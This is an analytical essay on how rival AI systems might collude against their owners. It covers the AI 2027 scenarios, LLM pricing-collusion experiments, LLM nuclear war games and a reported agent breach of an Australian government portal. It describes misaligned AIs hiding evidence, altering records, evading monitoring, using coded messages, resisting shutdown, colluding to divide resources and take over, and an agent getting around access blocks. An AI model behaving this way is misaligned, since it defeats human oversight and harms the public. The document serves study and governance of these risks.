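The joint design is the least convincing part of this deal. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, while DeepCent-2 was only slightly superhuman at the start of that year. A much weaker partner might not notice if Agent-5 built Consensus-1 to favour its own goals. DeepCent-2 could probably best protect itself by threatening to tell Beijing what it knows, but that threat stops working once the new chips are in place.

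### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and questions them separately. The copies all give the simplest excuse, that their methods are too complicated for people to understand. When researchers press them on the details, they contradict each other. This fits Schelling's finding that people who can't communicate can often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out.

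OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and later builds Safer-4, which is superintelligent and loyal. China is afraid of falling further behind, so it picks a quick method of aligning its own system, DeepCent-2, and the method fails. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed. The tests find nothing wrong, though DeepCent-2 may already control the security of the machines that run them.

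A month later DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. AI 2027 suggests that it might hide the message in euphemisms in its public writing, which Safer-4 would understand and DeepCent-2 could deny. DeepCent-2 wants computing power and interesting research tasks for the rest of time, and does not care what happens to China. The two systems divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because America is stronger. DeepCent-2 will also help America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

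Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but the Chinese government hears only about a peace treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

Only the Chinese system betrays its owner here, so this is close to a half-ordered attack, except that the system offers itself instead of waiting for America to recruit it. Reporting the plot to the White House does not stop it, because the White House gains from DeepCent-2's betrayal and has no reason to warn Beijing. Beijing might not have believed a warning either.

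Consensus-1 enforces this deal too. Its first priority is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, and both countries gradually switch to chips that can run only Consensus-1. According to the scenario, this removes the need for trust. If a country breaks the treaty when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight the AIs on those chips as well as everything the other country has.

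Simple arithmetic supports this for equal powers. If chips measure strength and each country has 100 units, a country that defects after 30% of the chips have been replaced has 70 units against 130. But in this ending America has five times as much computing power as China. With 500 units against 100, America could defect at the same point and still have 350 units against 250. It becomes the weaker side only after 40% of the chips have been replaced. China would therefore have to trust America through the early months, although replacing the most important chips first would shorten that period.

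### The 2026 scenario: a stolen AI finds a partner

In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, but this doesn't happen in either ending. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the story, later explored the possibility in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The main changes in this scenario are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

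Early in 2027, Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's Agent-2, and DeepCent retrains it as Deep-1. Agent-4 also descends from Agent-2, so the future partners are related. By September, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. It could smuggle out its own weights, but it would have little computing power, no excuse if OpenBrain noticed, and no powerful allies. Instead, Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence.

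The thieves unknowingly help Agent-4 by carrying it past the barriers between the two countries. DeepCent gives the stolen weights to Deep-1 and tells it to learn what it can. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, starts a few copies of Agent-4 and evades DeepCent's monitoring to talk to them. Having the weights also lets Deep-1 test Agent-4 as often as it likes before it commits to anything.

Deep-1 chooses to cooperate with Agent-4, and they form something like a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems work together throughout DeepCent. Agent-4 contributes better algorithms, which make Deep-1 much more capable, and Deep-1 contributes chips and the Chinese government's trust. Each system keeps its own goals, so the arrangement is closer to explicit coordination than to a full merger.

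According to the AI Futures Project's commentary, each system would prefer to cooperate only until it could seize power alone, and then defect. Neither ever gets strong enough to do that, so they still need each other and keep cooperating.

This explanation works less well after the first few weeks. In late October, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution. By then Deep-1, renamed Deep-2, is almost as capable as Agent-4 and already has Agent-4's ideas. Agent-4 has smuggled some copies onto cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services abroad, but it has little left to offer Deep-2. Deep-2 stays loyal anyway. Its best reason to do so is that neither system could hope to beat the United States alone.

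### The third AI and the treaty

The third important system is Elara-3, which belongs to one of OpenBrain's American competitors and is mostly aligned. Before the shutdown, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and neither covers for the other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. This leaves the human experts unsure, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

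In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen start using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many conventional weapons and begin work on biological ones, but never get into any country's nuclear command system. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. A world war might help them, but the United States limits its response when Iranian drones destroy an American company's data centre in December.

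The two systems then offer Elara-3 a settlement. People can keep the Earth. Deep-2 will get 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining 25%. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. Other governments see only a treaty to control AI weapons.

The side likely to win a war settles for a quarter, which is odd. In the scenario, it does so because Elara-3 dislikes risk and wants to avoid mass deaths. Suppose its side has a 90% chance of winning. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, a quarter is better than fighting only if war would destroy more than 72% of the value of victory. If a quarter is worth half as much to it as the whole, the figure falls to 44%. A war fought with engineered viruses might well be that destructive, but the deal depends on Elara-3 thinking so.

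Enforcing the deal is painful at first, because chips that can run only Consensus-1 take most of a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. The AIs are not completely sure they gave it the right goals, but it keeps to the agreement. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government, and America leads a world government that has lost three quarters of space.

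### What the deals assume

The authors defend some of the conditions for these deals and simply stipulate others:

| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems | Argued at length for Agent-4, stipulated for DeepCent-2 | Argued briefly for DeepCent-2; the American system is loyal | Carried over for Agent-4, stipulated for Deep-1 |
| A channel | Stipulated | Coded public writing, suggested as one possibility | Theft of weights, explained; later contact with Elara-3, stipulated |
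| Owners who delegate | Argued at length | Argued at length | Argued |
| Few systems | Stipulated | Stipulated, then a government takeover of rival firms | Three close American firms, soon combined into one |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 becomes misaligned because its training rewards success at difficult tasks but reliably rewards honesty only where someone can check it. Agent-4 therefore learns to succeed and to look honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals such training would produce, and say they chose one hypothesis to be concrete. An attack on both owners would require the Chinese AI to be misaligned too, which they discuss much less.

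The scenarios are most persuasive about why leaders delegate more and more to AI. At each step, OpenBrain's leaders have a reason to rely on their AI a little more, usually that DeepCent is close behind, and DeepCent's leaders reason the same way.

The small number of AI systems matters more to these deals than the stories suggest. *AI 2027* has one leading American company, because its authors did not want to single out a real one, and puts its competitors three to nine months behind. The 2026 scenario starts with a closer race, but a company merger and a presidential order leave only one American developer by November. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether antitrust law would allow such a merger. No version has a dozen separately trained systems that could each expose the plot. Elara-3 exposes it, and the deal survives only because Elara-3's owner is offered a share.

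### Criticism and revisions

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which draws on a report in The Guardian. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, objected that the real world's enormous inertia would delay such complete social change. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence.

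These disagreements are mostly about dates, which the deals do not depend on much. The AI Futures Project expects many of the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035. How fast AI improves once it can do its own research matters more, because a slower pace would give owners time to notice problems and respond.

Kokotajlo has conceded a different flaw, that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown too easily in the slowdown ending. He found the politics of the 2026 scenario slightly too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Such exercises mainly show what the players find plausible.

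Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised problems with the deal. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove to Elara-3 that they are dangerous while keeping their weapons secret. America could bomb any laboratory they revealed, but without evidence Elara-3 might think they were bluffing. In the story Elara-3 already suspects them, which makes the threat easier to believe, but suspicion is a weak basis for giving up three quarters of the universe. The same reader asked why other governments would sign when America's sudden generosity ought to look suspicious. According to the scenario's commentary, the leaders think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AIs can easily trick them, and the main alternative is war. Another reader thought the plot relied too heavily on stolen weights and on governments giving up their negotiating power.

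*AI 2027* and the later scenario both end with Consensus-1, but they are not independent support for the idea. The later scenario's main author took it from *AI 2027* and admits that a lack of imagination may explain the similarity, though the author also tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both. The deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and the author chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

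The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan for avoiding these outcomes. Before the AIs could make a deal, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. All AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

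The plan could make collusion harder because a plot might have to include dozens of systems instead of two or three, and more people would be looking for signs of it. But it could also make collusion easier by helping the systems predict one another. If every developer can copy the best published methods, their systems will probably become more alike, and each system could learn a great deal about how the others were trained.

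## Pricing algorithms of competing firms that learn to keep prices high

Competing firms increasingly let software set their prices, and economists have found that these programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. This is the best-measured case of tacit coordination between AI systems with rival owners.

When competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so, economists call it tacit collusion. Two petrol stations on the same road normally undercut each other until prices reach the competitive level, where neither can gain by changing only its own price. Both would earn more at the monopoly price, which a single owner of both stations would choose. But if one station charges that much, its rival can undercut it and take its customers.

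### How the threat of a price war keeps prices up

Suppose each station earns 10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day. From the next day on, its rival charges the competitive price and both earn 6 a day. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a unit of tomorrow's profit is worth to a station today. A patient station has a δ close to 1.

Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10 / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good if 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. In general, collusion is stable if both parties' patience satisfies:

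δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The punishment works only if the rival notices the price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that detects a cut with probability ρ. With the same profits, the patience threshold becomes 5 / (5 + 4ρ). It rises from 0.56 when detection is certain to 0.71 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ is 0.1. If the rival never notices a cut, no station is patient enough to keep its price high.

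Collusion can last when the condition holds, but it may not start, because charging the competitive price every day is also stable, however patient the stations are. The stations need to see only each other's past prices, whereas the programs that cooperate in a single game do so by reading each other's code.

### Simple learning programs and German petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could learn this behaviour by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be after each combination of recent prices. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table with the result. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could communicate only through prices.

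In 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting, the programs typically reached prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

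The punishments matter because high prices alone do not prove collusion. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits held back even more output than far-sighted ones. Such programs cannot be responding to a threat of punishment, so they may just have failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of those that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing that suggested it had adopted the software. Stations that chose to adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption by a chain's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

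Margins, the difference between price and cost, rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose when both had adopted the pricing software but not when only one had. The software more likely raised margins by weakening competition than by better judging what drivers would pay, since that should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

Some of the competing stations may have been running the same pricing program. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a program sold by the company a2i Systems. Similarly, an American company and a Chinese ministry might both run the AI model Kimi.

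### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that its competitor was a computer.

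Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. When the instructions said that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was still $1.69, 15% above the competitive level. When they instead stressed profit again, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. In a February 2026 repeat using the second set of instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 charged $1.79 on average.

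The agents' plans mentioned avoiding a price war in 221 of about 88,000 sentences. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The effects are small, but they show that the written plans influenced prices.

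In theory, telling the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at $1.69. The extra sentence even made them write about price wars more often.

An owner could easily miss this behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered that it would not. Two honest owners could therefore each check their own system, find nothing wrong and still overcharge their customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn more generally that some failures arise between different organisations' agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

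### Which differences between sellers weaken collusion

The sellers in these experiments were nearly identical, whereas American and Chinese AI systems differ. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers separately, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. They told patient agents to use a discount factor (δ), the weight given to future profits, of 0.95 and impatient agents to use 0.

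| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
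| One large and one small language model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round.

An impatient seller gives no weight to later punishment, so it has no reason to pass up a quick profit. In one run, a patient seller could not make its impatient competitor give weight to future profits. The impatient seller stayed around $1.60, and the patient one settled at $1.65, apparently to avoid being undercut further.

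The exchange of signals failed when only one seller could see the other's prices. The seller without that data kept its price at $1.60. The better-informed seller tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55 to take some of the other's customers. Regulators have also restricted such signals between human firms. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to.

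A Q-learning program disrupted collusion for a different reason. The language model held its price steady and wrote that this would encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model lowered its own in response. But Keppo and colleagues had trained the Q-learning program only against another Q-learning program, then gave it at most 1,000 rounds with the language model. Such programs usually need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so the result does not rule out collusion between the two over a longer run.

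Pairing a large model with a small one made little difference to the final price. The large model (32 billion parameters) kept its price fairly steady near $1.82, while the small one (14 billion) experimented more and gradually learned to follow. Once the small model had settled on prices between $1.80 and $1.85, the large one undercut it slightly at $1.75 without starting a price war. The pair took more than twice as long to reach this arrangement as two equal models did. Both models came from the same developer and family, so the experiment tested the effect of unequal capability but not of different origins.

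### How much the number of sellers matters

The percentages for three, four and five sellers need correcting. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers, and it falls as more join. The demand formula they used gives these figures:

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
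| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, though they may have settled on $2.00 because it is a round number. Five sellers never reached a stable price but still charged 15% more than they would have under full competition. Adding sellers therefore weakened collusion only from the fourth onwards, and the original percentages overstate how much.

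Lack of patience does not explain the decline, because all these sellers had a patience level (δ) of 0.95. With the same demand formula, the δ needed to hold the monopoly price rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.62 with five, so five sellers could have sustained a high price if they had found one together. Their written reasoning showed growing uncertainty about what the others would do.

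Collusion was also less fragile with another model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Replacing one with an impatient seller lowered the average to $2.00, and limiting one seller's data lowered it to $2.09. Both changes weakened collusion, as before, but prices stayed above the monopoly price.

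### Mixing American and Chinese models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same market, which is closer to the case of rival powers. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, and each of 11 combinations of models had 20 runs. Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit.

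In markets with four copies of one model, Claude sellers scored 79%, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and OpenAI's GPT sellers −15%. Customers did not benefit from the negative score, because the GPT sellers' prices often drifted so high that many buyers left the market.

When two DeepSeek sellers faced two American ones, the result depended on the American model:

| Two DeepSeek sellers with | Collusion in the mixed market | Average of the two single-model markets |
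|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini sellers | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude sellers | 33% | 52% |
| Two GPT sellers | −11% | 4% |

Gemini sellers always opened at $3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and prices in their markets also tended to settle high. DeepSeek sellers lowered their prices as the Gemini sellers did but stayed about 6 cents cheaper, so they earned more than the Gemini sellers that had kept the price up. Claude sellers opened lower, at $2.50, and DeepSeek's early price cuts led them to drop their prices further.

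Across all combinations, mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No particular pair had an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Only the market with one seller from each developer was clearly less collusive, at 2%. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

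Lee also describes an experiment from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Mixed pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using models from different developers is therefore weak protection by itself. It helps when one of the models is unpredictable to the others, as GPT was. Only 11 of the 100 markets that included GPT settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

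### What carries over to an attack

Some of these findings should apply to a joint attack. More participants and more varied systems make it harder to reach a common plan, which supports two of Drexler's conditions. A large gap in capability offers less protection, because the weaker system can follow the stronger one, so an American lead over China would not by itself stop their systems from cooperating.

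But pricing agents do what their owners tell them to do, which is to raise profits, and customers bear the cost. The experiments therefore don't test whether a system would develop goals its owner does not want, which an attack that no owner ordered would require. In most of them, nobody tried to prevent the coordination, and where researchers did try, the results were mixed. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell to $1.04, close to cost. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a similar instruction did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A misaligned system might ignore such an instruction.

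The biggest difference between pricing and an attack is that sellers can see each other's prices and set them repeatedly, while an attack may happen only once. In the petrol station example, a station that trades for a single day earns 15 by undercutting and 10 by cooperating, and its rival has no later day on which to punish it. If one system secretly reports a plot, its partner may get no chance to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation that keeps prices high would not deter the report.

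Preparations for an attack could be more like pricing. For instance, if two monitoring systems cover for each other every day, each could respond to the other's alarm by raising its own, so both might stay silent for years. Their silence would be less stable if both knew the date of the attack. Neither would have a reason to stay silent on the last day, so neither could reward silence the day before by promising silence on the last day. The same reasoning would remove the reason to stay silent on each earlier day.

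Owners can also reduce the number of rounds that the systems can expect to play together by replacing them more often. δ then has to include the chance that both systems will still be running in the next round. With the profits used above, even perfectly patient systems would stop cooperating if the chance of either being replaced before the next round was above 4/9, or 44%. A new release every six months would have little effect on cooperation between systems that interact every day, but a large effect if they interact only once or twice a year.

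Not all the coordination in these markets depends on punishment, though. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices stayed high largely because the sellers stopped changing them. Habits like this do not rely on a threat, so they could also affect a one-off decision. In Lee's markets, however, this habit sometimes left prices stuck at $3.00, where every seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

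Pricing agents can also make mistakes and try again. In Lee's markets, most sellers that settled on a price did so within about 30 rounds, while some of those in Keppo and colleagues' tests took several hundred. A failed attempt to raise the price along the way cost them a little profit. An AI system that approaches a foreign military system and fails may not get a second try. Messages could reduce the need for trial and error. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Models in that experiment could message each other, and they used the messages to collude.

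## AI models playing rival nuclear powers

Sellers can all profit from high prices, so pricing agents can earn more for their owners by cooperating, even when those owners compete. A war game gives AI models much less reason to cooperate, because each model plays a government that is trying to beat its rivals. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulations where copies of one model ran all eight imaginary countries. Several of the models tended to escalate conflicts.

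In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. The crises included a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

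Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

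### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The true figure may be a little lower because Payne counted every action at or above that level of escalation, and some of the higher ones, such as threatening a strategic strike, don't involve firing a weapon. The table covers the 14 times each model played a national leader, 12 against other models and two in the game against a copy of itself.

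| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Beat other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Beat other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

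Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another. (A few of the paper's footnotes describe these as deliberate choices of all-out war, but its main text explains that the simulation escalated them.)

Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return to their starting position, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cost a country its allies, which encouraged this view of concessions.

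Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions and after 18% of those at the level of tactical use.

### Trust and deception

Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but when it took a more serious action, in the range that includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time. Its opponents did not adjust, although their record of earlier turns showed the pattern.

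Two AI systems that want to plot together might start by exchanging small favours to find out whether they can trust each other, but Claude's behaviour on small matters would have been a poor guide to its behaviour on large ones.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was predictably restrained, so its opponents attacked it without much fear of retaliation. In one game with a deadline, its threats went further than its actions for the first 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation then escalated to all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats.

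GPT-5.2's change under a deadline resembles the problem a price cartel faces on its last day, when nobody can punish a member for cheating afterwards. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of other details in those scenarios.

The models were quite good at predicting each other in the games without deadlines. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Two systems from rival developers could therefore learn a lot about each other from behaviour alone, as they would need to do to coordinate tacitly. In these games, though, the models used what they learned to gain an advantage.

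### What the games show about rivalry

The models adopted the rivalry in their instructions. They wrote about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, and they deceived each other to win territory. This supports the view that ownership divides AI systems, since if a government tells its model to defeat an adversary, the model may simply try.

Two copies of the same model did not reliably cooperate. The game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout on turn 7, and the game between two copies of Gemini lasted nine turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, but GPT-5.2 was also restrained against other models when there was no deadline, so its restraint may not have come from playing a copy of itself. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, however, several models cooperated once the researchers told them that the other player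 was identical.

But Payne's games cannot show whether misaligned systems would stay loyal to their sides. Like the pricing agents, the models got their goals from their instructions. They also had no way to conspire, because every available action was a more or less aggressive move towards the other country, and none harmed both governments. The closest they could come to cooperating was for both sides to hold back.

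The models may also have been playing a part. Their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Claude, playing that leader, planned to use this reputation to keep its opponent uncertain. A model trained on a lot of writing about Cold War strategy can play a hawk convincingly without any lasting preference for one country over another. A more direct test would be to give the two models a private channel and something to gain by betraying both governments, and see whether they used the channel.

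### Escalation without coordination

The games point to a different danger, in which two systems, each serving its owner, escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene. The systems do not have to be disloyal, trust each other or share a plan. Each reacts to the other, as in tacit coordination, but each would do better if the other stopped. Hammond and colleagues would class this as conflict, the opposite of collusion.

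Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A technical fault or a government's decision starts the crisis, a military system acts, the action does damage, and the injured country responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can start another round. An invented example shows how this could happen:

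1. An American company's AI agent is collecting shipping data and gets past the login page of a Chinese port authority. Nobody at the company notices.
2. A Chinese defensive system traces the intrusion to an American data centre and automatically disables the servers it came from.
3. Some of those servers also process satellite images for the American armed forces, which lose part of their view of the Chinese coast.
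4. An American monitoring system detects a Chinese cyberattack and a loss of satellite images at the same moment. It has learned to treat that combination as a possible preparation for a strike, so it disables a Chinese military network.
5. Chinese commanders, who know only that their network has failed under an American attack, have a few minutes to decide what to do. They retaliate against American satellites.

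The agent in step 1 exceeded its instructions, but a faulty sensor could have started the same chain of events. The Chinese and American defensive systems both did what their owners had built them to do.

Such a chain is worth worrying about even if each step is unlikely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious events a year. One side's system wrongly responds to 1% of them, and the other side's system wrongly hits back at 10% of those responses, a higher rate because it has detected a real attack. Each event then has a 0.1% chance of leading to a mistaken retaliation, but the chance of at least one over the year is about 63%. If a person has to approve each retaliation and stops nine mistakes out of ten, that chance falls to about 10%.

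That improvement depends on the person having time to think and some information besides the system's recommendation. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese expert responding to Sisson, warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person often does little more than give formal approval. Someone who approves whatever the system recommends would leave the risk at 63%.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to AI, because elected leaders would face a public outcry and authoritarian ones are even less willing to give up such power. This is a good reason to doubt that anything like Payne's games will happen with real weapons. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But the automated systems in the example cause a crisis without controlling any nuclear weapons.

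Payne's games also suggest that AI advisers might not help clear up an accident. After one accidental escalation, Gemini planned to exploit its opponent's impression that it was willing to take risks. An adviser that reasoned this way might recommend not telling the other government that the escalation was an accident.

### The breach of an Australian government website

A real agent has already done something like step 1. On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent read public and non-public files, but the government does not believe it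 reached any personal information.

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It also wrote files to an internal server. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. The company emailed a public mailbox at the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

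The news broke during President Xi's visit to Washington. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile actions with no political decision behind them. The breach might look hostile to its target, but the agent was trying to finish its task, and nothing in the published account suggests that it aimed to harm Australia.

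Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the agent had entered a Chinese military network instead, the Chinese government would have had much more reason to suspect an American intelligence operation. The US government could not have explained the intrusion, because OpenAI did not know about it for 54 days.

### Proposals for red lines and a hotline

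American and Chinese experts have been discussing such accidents since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue has survived because of mutual interest rather than trust, as both governments recognise that AI could cause an escalation neither wants.

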